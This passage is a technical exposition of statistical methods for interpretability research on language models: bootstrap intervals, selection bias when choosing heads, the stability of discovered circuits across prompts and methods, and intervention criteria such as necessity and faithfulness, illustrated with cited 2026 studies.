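Suppose we want an interval for the difference of differences from the previous section, which is how much a group's effect changes between two values of a variable. Each prompt then has four outcomes, one for each combination of the variable's value and the state of the group (intact or ablated). A paired cluster bootstrap works as follows:

1. Sort the prompts into clusters, such as templates. Keep all four outcomes of a prompt in the same cluster.
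2. Draw clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. A cluster drawn twice counts twice.
3. Average each of the four outcomes over the drawn clusters and calculate the sensitivity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Keeping the four outcomes together matters because they share much of their variation. If a template raises the logit difference equally in all four runs, the sensitivity doesn't change. Drawing the outcomes separately would still count this variation as uncertainty and make the interval too wide. Drawing single prompts instead of templates usually makes the interval too narrow.

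Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used this kind of bootstrap in a mediation analysis. On 500 questions, they pushed the activations of Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence, at eight strengths, and recorded whether the model declined to answer. Each bootstrap resample drew questions at random and kept all eight results for each one drawn. The effect that passed through the model's confidence in its answers was −0.55 in log-odds per unit of strength, with an interval from −0.65 to −0.47. This interval does not include the uncertainty in the direction of the push, which they had estimated from 50 other trials.

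If a template has many prompts, researchers can also resample the prompts within each template they draw. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did this for four Pythia models early in training, when the models wrongly prefer the repeated name in the Mary and John task. Replacing the outputs of heads that favour this name with their averages on other prompts improved the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80, and all four intervals excluded zero. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to gain on a name that wasn't in the prompt, all four estimates were still positive, but only two intervals excluded zero.

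The bootstrap is less reliable with few clusters. For a simple average over eight clusters with normally distributed results, the percentile interval is about a fifth too narrow.

### Comparing two groups

Suppose group A has a sensitivity of 0.50, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.89, and group B has a sensitivity of 0.30, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.69. These data are compatible with equal sensitivities, because B's interval includes 0.50. So although only A's interval excludes zero, we can't conclude that A responds to the variable more than B does.

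The right test is an interval for the difference between the two sensitivities. In step 3 of the bootstrap, we calculate both sensitivities from the same drawn clusters and subtract one from the other. In step 5, we take the percentiles of these differences. The resulting interval depends on how the two estimates vary together. Both rows of the table are compatible with the intervals given above for A and B.

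| Correlation between the two estimates | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.35 to 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.38 |

The sensitivities of A and B are highly correlated if the same templates raise both. The groups may then clearly differ even though their separate intervals overlap almost completely. Li and colleagues used matched resamples to compare two ways of choosing eight heads. The joint scores differed by only 0.039, but the interval for the difference, from 0.015 to 0.065, excluded zero.

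The same mistake can arise when comparing two sets of prompts. Mazaheri measured how much a patch's effect depends on one direction in the activations. Removing this direction lowered the rate of the predicted answer by 12 percentage points (interval 0 to 28) on the 25 passages used to choose the layer and head, and by 21.8 points (interval 10.9 to 32.7) on 55 other passages. The difference is 9.8 points, and an approximate interval for it, calculated from the two published ones, runs from −8 to 28. That interval includes zero, so these results don't establish Mazaheri's description of the effect as stronger on the new passages.

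### Choosing heads and testing them on the same prompts

Suppose a researcher ranks 384 heads by how much their direct contribution changes with a variable, but no head truly responds to it and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 logits. If the errors are independent, the 12 highest estimates will average about 0.22 logits and sum to about 2.7. An interval for the sum calculated from the same prompts will run from about 2.0 to 3.4, although the true value is zero. A bootstrap that keeps the 12 heads fixed doesn't correct this, because it resamples the same prompts that were used to select the heads.

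The simplest way to remove the bias is to choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, but this leaves fewer prompts for each step. The interval also describes only the chosen heads, and doesn't account for the possibility that other prompts might have led to a different choice.

The claim determines how much the test prompts should differ from those used to choose the heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how cues in a prompt sway a model's answer. It chose heads in Gemma-2-2B using 20 cases in which a suggested answer had changed the model's choice, then tested them on 20 other cases. This supports a claim about suggested answers but not about other types of cue. Dahiya and Blondin separated their data more strictly. After choosing the heads, they divided the remaining names and templates into two non-overlapping sets, one for calculating the replacement outputs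 and one for measuring the effect.

Another remedy is to repeat the choice of heads inside the bootstrap. In each resample, the researcher chooses heads using the drawn clusters and tests them on the clusters left out, which are about 37% of the total if there are many clusters. Testing on the drawn clusters would bring the bias back. The results show how well this way of choosing heads performs on average and how much its performance varies when the choice changes. They don't provide an interval for any particular group, and the method requires hundreds of searches. Held-out prompts are therefore the better option for a claim about a specific group of heads.

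Li and colleagues also reran their whole search to test whether it would find equally good heads if the count had no effect. In each of 99 trials with randomly ordered symbols, they randomly swapped the labels "high count" and "low count" within pairs of prompts, then chose and tested heads again. With the real labels, the chosen heads scored 2.69 logits on a combined measure of removal and match. No trial reached this score, so the p-value was 0.01, the lowest that 99 trials can give.

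However, this test is easy to pass. The score cannot exceed the total count effect, and random swaps reduce that total from about 3 logits to around 0.3. Any group responsible for more than about a third of the real effect would probably pass. The test therefore rules out the possibility that the search alone produced the result, but is only weak evidence that these heads are better than others.

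Deciding when to stop collecting data is also a form of selection. If a researcher checks the interval after every batch of prompts and stops when it excludes zero, false positives become more common. Asiaee gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. With 1,000 tests scored between 0 and 1, the simplest version has a margin of ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 when the number of tests is fixed in advance. A version that adapts to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

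### Testing many components

Testing 96 heads at the 5% level produces about five false positives on average if none of the heads has an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Mazaheri used, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the N p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/N, and counts the first k results as significant.

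The Benjamini–Hochberg method makes little correction when most components respond. With 94 significant results out of 96, its threshold is 0.049, close to the uncorrected 0.05. This is reasonable for a claim about heads, but the corrected results are still tests of heads, not of layers.

A correction also accounts only for the uncertainty already reflected in the p-values. In a second task, where the model tracks objects as they swap places, Mazaheri patched 42 components under four random assignments of counterfactual prompts to clean prompts. After correction, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components were significant, but only 14 were significant every time. Most of the components whose significance varied between assignments were single heads with very small effects. Each bootstrap kept the assignment fixed, so its intervals didn't include this variation. Researchers could include it by giving each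 clean prompt several counterfactuals and averaging the results before resampling.

The 14 stable components may not be the only real ones. If each of the four experiments independently had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all four would detect it only 41% of the time.

### How many prompts does a shortlist need?

Searches often begin by ranking all heads on a quick score and keeping the best for further tests. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far sampling error can distort such a ranking. Their score is the average change in a head's direct contribution between the high-count and low-count prompts of a pair. Let ν be the noise in this change from pair to pair, which is the standard deviation if the changes are normally distributed.

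For one head and n independent pairs, the chance that the measured score is wrong by more than u is at most 2exp(−nu²/2ν²). For M heads, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than u is at most M times as large. Setting this to δ and solving for u gives

u = ν √(2 ln(2M/δ) / n)

With 384 heads, 96 pairs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), u = ν √(2 ln(15,360) / 96) ≈ 0.448ν. With 95% probability, every head's score is within about 0.45 noise units of its true value. The figure for a single head would be 0.28, so covering all 384 heads widens the margin by a factor of just about 1.6. The bound is only slightly pessimistic, since a Bonferroni correction for normally distributed scores would give 0.39.

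To guarantee that the shortlist contains exactly the right heads, the true scores of the heads just above and just below its edge must differ by more than 0.896ν, because the upper head might score 0.448ν too low and the lower one 0.448ν too high. Guaranteeing the right shortlist with a gap of only 0.1ν would take about 7,700 pairs.

Li and colleagues ranked heads on 48 prompts per count rather than 96, which raises the error to 0.634ν and the necessary gap to 1.27ν. They kept 192 of the 384 heads, so the edge was in the middle of the ranking, where neighbouring heads probably have very similar scores and the guarantee is unlikely to apply. This may not matter much in practice, because only heads with scores close to the edge could be wrongly dropped. The same reasoning guarantees a place for any head whose true score exceeds that of the best head below the edge by 1.27ν.

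The bound also requires the pairs to be independent, so copies of a single pair count once. It covers only the ranking by direct contribution, and a head can have an important effect through later components without ranking highly.

### Shares of an uncertain total

Expressing a group's effect as a share of the total effect adds the total's uncertainty. Suppose the group's effect is 0.3 logits in each of three resamples, while the total is 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1. The group's share is then 60%, 300% and −300%. When the total could plausibly be zero, an ordinary confidence interval for the share is not very informative.

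In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, replacing a jet's particles with those of another jet raised the logit difference by only 0.068, so the total effect of restoring the original particles was −0.068 logits. The effects of restoring single heads ranged from 4.25 to −2.95 times this total, or about −0.29 to 0.20 logits. An error of 0.07 in the total could bring it close to zero or double it, and a slightly larger error could reverse the sign of every multiple.

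Li and colleagues calculate intervals for their normalised scores only from resamples in which the total is at least 0.01 logits. This avoids division by zero, but a group effect of 0.05 would still count as 500% of a total of 0.01. The interval also describes only the resamples that passed the filter.

Asiaee instead limits each prompt's share to between 0% and 100%, as the intervals for bounded scores require. This biases the average upward because it removes negative errors but keeps positive ones. For example, a component that restores −50% on one prompt and 50% on another has an average share of zero, but limiting the shares raises the average to 25%. An interval for the effect in logits doesn't require this limit.

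### A bootstrap filter for edges

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap to decide which edges belong in a circuit. Some edges have unstable scores. In GPT-2 small, on the Mary and John task, 9.1% of edges had positive scores on some of ten samples and negative scores on others. To keep only edges with a consistent sign, the researchers scored every edge on τ bootstrap samples and calculated the interval

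μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ

where μ is the mean of the τ scores and σ is their standard deviation. They kept an edge if this interval was entirely on the correct side of a fixed threshold.

The problem is the division by √τ. The standard deviation of the bootstrap scores already estimates the standard error of the edge's score, so an approximate 95% interval would be μ ± 1.96σ. Dividing by √τ instead gives the uncertainty in estimating the mean over infinitely many resamples of the same prompts, which can be made arbitrarily small by running more resamples, without adding any prompts.

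The table shows the consequences for an edge with a mean score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12, using a threshold of zero. The last column gives the approximate chance that an edge with no true effect would pass, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Bootstrap samples | Filter's interval | Edge kept? | Chance of keeping an edge with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.005 to 0.205 | No | 47% |
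| 10 | 0.026 to 0.174 | Yes | 57% |
| 15 | 0.039 to 0.161 | Yes | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.093 to 0.107 | Yes | 95% |

Without the division, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.34, which includes zero. About a fifth of this edge's bootstrap scores would be negative, so passing the filter doesn't even guarantee a consistent sign. With a threshold of zero, more computation also makes the filter less strict, when it should make it stricter.

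The filter can still help discard weak edges. Nikankin and colleagues used ten bootstrap samples in their main results. On the validation data, the filter improved a measure of how much task performance the circuits recover for all six pairs of model and task. They then combined the filter with an optimiser that chooses the edges with the highest total score. The average gain over the standard method was 0.147 on the validation data, which they had used to choose this combination, but only 0.024 on the test data. The gain was smaller on the test data in all six cases and negative in two. Selection bias would produce this pattern, although differences between the two data sets may also have contributed.

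## Would other prompts or another method select the same groups?

Other prompts or another method often select different components and connections. Repeating a search on slightly different prompts, or with different settings, can change much of the resulting circuit. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because two circuits with few connections in common may still perform the same computation.

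The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges have a Jaccard index of 15/25, or 0.6.

### Repeating the search on resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the Mary and John task, the greater-than task and a subject-verb agreement task, in which the model chooses the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole search on each, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They also ran the search on newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

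First they measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Exact patching of every edge takes a lot of compute, so they did it only in GPT-2 small. They mention only the Mary and John task in the main text, but they also plot exact scores for the greater-than task and name both tasks among the study's limitations. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean, and with gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean.

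An average score can be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a new sample of prompts can still change the circuit by adding or removing edges with scores near the cut-off.

The table gives the average Jaccard index and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The last two columns exclude the agreement task in every row because the paraphrasing experiment left it out. Their averages are calculated from the published results for each model.

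| Prompts | Jaccard index | Circuit error | Jaccard index, without agreement | Circuit error, without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% | 0.80 | 15% |

Circuits found with bootstrap samples agree less than circuits found with new datasets, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. On the Mary and John task, the circuit error for the two Llama models was 66% and 69% with bootstrap samples but 15% and 22% with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the size of the datasets, so the figures don't establish that circuits are more sensitive to sampling than to wording.

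Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Of the eight combinations of model and task with published bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on the agreement task meets the threshold. It scores 1.00, but with similar settings its circuit for this task had a single edge. A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet, since two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge score 0.75.

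Many of the unstable circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. The Llama circuits for the Mary and John task and the agreement task gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the behaviour. The GPT-2 small circuits for the Mary and John task are more informative because their error was only 11%, and they had a Jaccard index of 0.67.

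The search settings also affect which edges are selected. On the greater-than task, seven settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model produced six circuits with nearly the same error, 19% or 20%, yet some of these shared hardly any edges with the median circuit (the lowest Jaccard index was 0.086). The six circuits may be equally good, or circuits this small, with 10 to 28 edges, may hardly affect the error whichever edges they contain.

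Some edges recur under almost any setting, but many others vary. Together, 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small included only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The edge from MLP 10 to the output was in 92% of the circuits, and the edge from MLP 9 to MLP 10 was in 89%. Hanna and colleagues had already found that these two MLPs raise the logits of later years.

### Three kinds of variance

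*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when it is found using new prompts from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is how much the circuit changes when the prompts are reworded using a different template. Sample-wise variance is how much a single fixed circuit's match to the full model varies from prompt to prompt.

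Their new estimator, CEAP, reduces only the resampling variance. Like integrated gradients, it uses the gradient g of the outcome at K steps from the counterfactual to the clean prompt, but it combines these gradients differently:

- integrated gradients = (a_K − a₀)/K · Σ g_k
- CEAP = Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a_k is the activation after k steps, and the sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. Integrated gradients give every step the same weight, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first step and from 3 to 4 in the second, and the outcome rises by the same amount as the activation until the activation reaches 3, then stays flat. The gradients are 1 and 0, and the true effect is 3. Integrated gradients give 4/2 × (1 + 0) = 2, and CEAP gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3.

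Wu and colleagues prove that when several branches simply add up, CEAP always ranks them by the size of their patching effects, while integrated gradients may not. They tested both methods on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts, searched for a circuit on each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits, keeping templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as those from integrated gradients, or more, and both methods' circuits matched the full model about equally well.

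To study rephrasing, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in different templates. For the agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them, so noise in single-prompt scores can't be the main reason the circuits differed. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering every way of expressing a task may be unattainable. Méloux and colleagues found much more similar circuits across paraphrases, possibly because they averaged scores over a whole dataset, which can blend the circuits for several templates into one.

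Sample-wise variance seems less serious. Wu and colleagues measure the difference between the circuit's response to the change of prompt and the full model's, as a share of the full model's response. When the full model's response is small, this share can be huge even if the difference is modest. The extreme errors in their experiments came mostly from prompts where that response was very small. Errors on such prompts are also larger because the response is spread more evenly over many edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures less of it.

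### Families of circuits

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also find that circuits vary systematically with the prompt. Their method traces a circuit from a single forward pass, without patching. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it splits the outputs of earlier components into the directions that the head's query and key weights use. It then removes the most influential pieces, one at a time, until the head stops attending to the token it is tracing. The removed pieces become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats these steps for the earlier heads that produced them.

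They traced a circuit for every Mary and John prompt that the model answered correctly, across both name orders and 15 wordings. Each circuit is a set of edges, each labelled with the direction it uses. They calculated the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between every pair of circuits and grouped the circuits with the smallest average distances. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear effect of wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording.

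The two families shared many components in GPT-2 small, but the name mover L9H9 received very different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, L9H9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

The difference could reflect two mechanisms, but part of it could also come from one mechanism carrying two values of a variable. Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about which position to avoid. That signal must differ between the two orders, even if the model handles both in the same way. Testing whether a circuit from one family also works on prompts from the other could separate these explanations, but Franco and colleagues did not do this.

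### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did run such a test, for a different kind of variation. The model's task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should produce D. They filled the sequences with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

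The circuits differed a great deal, and most of this variation appeared even between circuits for the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two circuits for different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference.

To test whether this difference matters, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one condition. If the added edges perform a computation that only rare words need, they should help with rare words and not with common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band.

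A positive control showed that the method can detect separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (−6% of the original gain, on average). In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models, circuits from different frequency bands again transferred well.

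The other causal test by Bayat Makou and colleagues is less convincing. They swapped the residual stream at the last token between bands, and in all models above 70 million parameters the answer followed the swapped activity at least 94% of the time. But the best results came from late layers, such as the last of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream may already contain the finished answer. Two different mechanisms that produce the same kind of answer could therefore pass this test.

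Whole circuits also transferred unevenly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. On the agreement task, four of the five models showed the opposite asymmetry. Still, the Pythia-1.4B circuits for common and rarer words are not fully interchangeable.

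These results are compatible with those of Franco and colleagues. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, so there was little reason to expect a separate mechanism. Changing the order of names or the wording of a sentence, however, can change which cues are available. "Many circuits, one mechanism" is well supported for word frequency in these two tasks, but each new kind of variation needs its own transfer test.

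Bayat Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons why the circuits differ: the search may be noisy, several small circuits may reproduce the same behaviour, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two. Showing the third would require ablating the alternative circuits separately and together. Gating experiments by Nam and colleagues also found several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap, but they don't show whether those sets work independently in the intact model.

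### Two nearly disjoint sets in Mamba-2

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studies Mamba, a type of language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of attending to all previous tokens. A gate controls how strongly each token changes the summary. In Mamba-2, the units of each head share one gate, and some gates open unusually wide at the start of a text or at a line break.

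One method selects heads whose gates respond specifically to the start of the text (set A), and the other selects the heads with the highest activation (set B). In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the sets have only 13 of 254 heads in common. This is about what chance would produce, since set A makes up about 5% of all heads. The table gives the increase in prediction loss from ablating each set, minus the increase from ablating the same number of random heads.

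| Model and predicted tokens | Set A | Set B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Ablating set B has at least as large an effect as ablating set A in every row, so a large effect doesn't show that set A is the only important set. However, the few heads that the sets share matter a lot. When they are excluded, ablating set A does less damage than ablating random heads in the smaller model, and ablating set B has no clear effect on the start of the text in the larger one. The bottom row is the only one where ablating either set is still clearly harmful without the shared heads.

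Two sets of heads that each have a large effect when ablated alone may perform different steps, so the result also does not show that they do the same job. Removing either a car's battery or its fuel pump stops the car, although the two parts do different things. If the two sets were perfect substitutes, ablating either one alone should do little damage, because the other could still do the job.

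The selection criterion can also be misleading. Changing the gate signal in set A's heads altered the loss by at most 0.16, but suppressing their outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. Jiang and Zhang report no comparable failure in Mamba-1, where each unit has its own gate, or in four Pythia models. They recommend also selecting heads by a second criterion and ablating those that only one criterion selects.

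### Consensus circuits

One response to instability is to keep only the edges on which several searches agree. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for the thresholds that researchers use to prune a large graph of effects down to a circuit. The method computes one graph for a prompt, prunes it with B different settings, and gives each edge the score

s(e) = (number of settings that keep edge e) / B

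Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Parekh calls edges contingent if they score at least 0.5 but below 1, because they may belong to alternative pathways, and treats edges below 0.5 as noise.

If every edge that survives the strictest setting also survives all the others, the consensus is just the strictest circuit. To avoid this, Parekh combines strict thresholds for components with lenient ones for edges, and the reverse. With three settings that ran from strict to lenient, the consensus was identical to a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B. With nine mixed settings, this happened on only 8 of the 50.

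The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that any setting kept. On 20 prompts, Parekh patched in the core's activations from a prompt with a different answer, which moved the output towards that answer by an average of 19.4. Patching the same number of random components moved it by 6.8, and patching components matched for estimated influence moved it by 1.6. Patching the components from all the settings moved it by 34.2, so the core contains important components but accounts for only 57% of the larger set's effect.

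An edge that survives different pruning settings doesn't depend on one particular threshold, but it might not survive a new prompt or another way of estimating effects. Every setting prunes the same graph, so if an edge's influence is overestimated there, all the settings may keep it. Agreement between settings also partly reflects the size of the estimated influence. In an analysis with 25 settings, the average influence of edges that survived all of them was about 70 times that of edges that survived only one.

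Keeping only the edges found in every circuit can also remove edges that the behaviour needs, because redundant edges may each appear in only some of the circuits. In the Pythia-1.4B study of word frequency, the edges common to all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three retained nearly all of it. Keeping the edges found in most of the searches therefore seems better when the circuits come from different samples of prompts.

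### What is being compared?

Two models' circuits can look similar or different depending on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some models were dense, and others were sparse, with most of their weights fixed at zero. The overlap between a dense and a sparse model was low, sometimes close to a random baseline, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads.

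Part of that agreement came from how Sheng and Fu handled ties. If many heads have equal scores, a fixed rule such as taking the lowest-numbered first can pick the same heads in both models for no meaningful reason. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. A high Jaccard index for heads is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many heads tied at the cut-off.

The choice between heads and edges also affects how well a circuit seems to work. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all five conditions, the Pythia-1.4B circuit performed poorly. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. They regard the higher figure as inflated, and I agree if the claim is about particular connections. A claim about a group of heads doesn't specify which connections matter, so keeping them all is a closer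 test of that claim, although it also leaves much more of the model intact.

### When does instability count against a group?

None of these studies sorts each new circuit into groups and checks whether the same groups return, so a low Jaccard index for edges doesn't directly measure how stable a grouping is. The closest evidence comes from Pythia-1.4B, where on average only 27% of a circuit's edges were common to all five frequency conditions. The common core still included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads. A claim that induction heads do the copying would therefore still hold even though the circuit's exact connections vary between conditions.

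Suppose a search on one half of the prompts selects four heads that seem to carry the position of a name, and a search on the other half selects three of the same heads and one new one. The Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6, well below the suggested threshold. This weakens the case for the exact list, because the evidence for the fourth head in each group is weak. The researcher can test whether the claim about position still holds by patching both groups on a third set of prompts in which only the position changes. If both patches move the answer as predicted and by similar amounts, the claim holds for either version of the group. A bootstrap interval for the difference between the two effects shows how similar they are.

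The claim about position is doubtful if one of the groups has no such effect, or if it carries the name instead. The original result may then have depended on the prompts used to choose the heads. If a group has the effect on new prompts in the original template but not in another template, the claim may hold for the original template but not for the whole task. The two families of circuits in GPT-2 small need this kind of check because averaging over both name orders could hide a group that matters in only one order.

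A claim that a group is the only one responsible for a behaviour is much easier to refute. A second set that has a large effect and shares no members with the first is enough to refute it, as with line breaks in the larger Mamba-2 model. The second set doesn't refute the weaker claim that the first group contributes to the behaviour, because ablating the first group still has an effect.

A group can be selected consistently and still be wrong, because a biased estimate can select the same wrong heads on every sample. A fixed rule for breaking ties can also make unrelated selections agree. If a group recurs in 95 of 100 resamples, the search is repeatable, but only an intervention on new prompts can test what the group does.

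## What must an intervention show before the attribution is accepted?

What an intervention must show depends on the claim. A model may need a group of heads for a behaviour that the group cannot produce by itself, or a group may be able to produce a behaviour that the model can also produce in other ways. Researchers use five criteria to separate these claims, and each corresponds to a different intervention.

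### Five criteria

As before, Y(∅) is the outcome of the intact model on the clean prompt, Y(C) is the outcome when the components in group C take their counterfactual values, and Y(V) is the outcome when all components do. V∖C is the set of components outside C.

- **Necessity:** patch the group and measure how much of the behaviour disappears, (Y(∅) − Y(C)) / (Y(∅) − Y(V)).
- **Sufficiency:** put the group's clean activations into the counterfactual run and measure how much of the behaviour appears. This is the group's denoising effect as a share of the total effect.
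- **Faithfulness:** patch everything except the group and measure how much of the behaviour remains, (Y(V∖C) − Y(V)) / (Y(∅) − Y(V)).
- **Completeness:** remove the same members from the circuit and from the full model. The circuit is complete if the two still behave alike, whichever members are missing.
- **Minimality:** remove each member from the circuit and check that the circuit's behaviour changes.

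Suppose head S detects a repeated name and switches on heads A and B, either of which can then produce the answer. Head D does nothing. On the counterfactual prompt, S, A and B are all off.

| Group | Necessity | Sufficiency | Faithfulness | Completeness | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Passes | Fails | – | – |
| S | Passes | Passes | Fails | – | – |
| S, A | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
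| S, A, B | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| S, A, B, D | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Head A is sufficient because its clean output already contains the answer, but it is not faithful because nothing switches it on when S is off. The circuit of S and A seems to match the model until we remove A from both, which leaves B in the model but not in the circuit. Adding B makes the circuit complete, but removing either A or B alone then has no effect, so one of them seems superfluous. To tell a backup such as B from an idle head such as D, we have to remove A first and then the head we are testing.

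Papers use "necessity" and "sufficiency" inconsistently. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The key to the cabinet". The circuit it identifies has 18 neurons and one attention head. The intact model preferred the correct verb by 3.48 in log probability. When the subject changed number, the preference for that same verb was −3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the preference from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Replacing them with activations from the sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number brought the preference to −2.29. Yao and colleagues call this effect sufficiency and calculate it as (3.48 + 2.29)/6.96, or 83%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use nearly the same formula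 to measure necessity. Both names make sense because the patch removes the original signal and supplies the opposite one, but readers have to check which operation a paper performed.

The circuit's 78% and 83% should also be compared with the effect of intervening on the whole region that Yao and colleagues searched. This limited part of the model contains the same head and about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit. Intervening on all of it gave 83% and 88%, so the circuit accounts for nearly all of the region's effect. The circuit is still incomplete, because a second head outside the region carries a weaker copy of the signal.

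None of the five criteria shows that a group is specific to the behaviour. A group might be necessary for agreement because the model needs it for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks:

specificity = min(1, necessity on the target task) − average of max(0, necessity on each other task)

If patching a group removes 90% of the target behaviour and has effects of 40%, 20%, 0% and −30% on four other tasks, its specificity is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The 0.15 is the mean effect on the other tasks, with the −30% counted as zero so that an improvement on one task doesn't offset damage to another.

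### Testing six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat a circuit as a set of edges and score it by how well it does the task.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. The null hypothesis is |P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < 0.1, so the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
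- **Independence:** the null hypothesis is that once the circuit is gone, the scores of the rest of the model are statistically independent of the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing an edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get a reference distribution, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the change, 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that the tested edge has a larger effect than a random edge more than 90% of the time. If the data reject this for any edge, after a Bonferroni correction, the circuit fails.

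In each test the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject it.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of a token | Compiled | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Passes | Passes | Passes |
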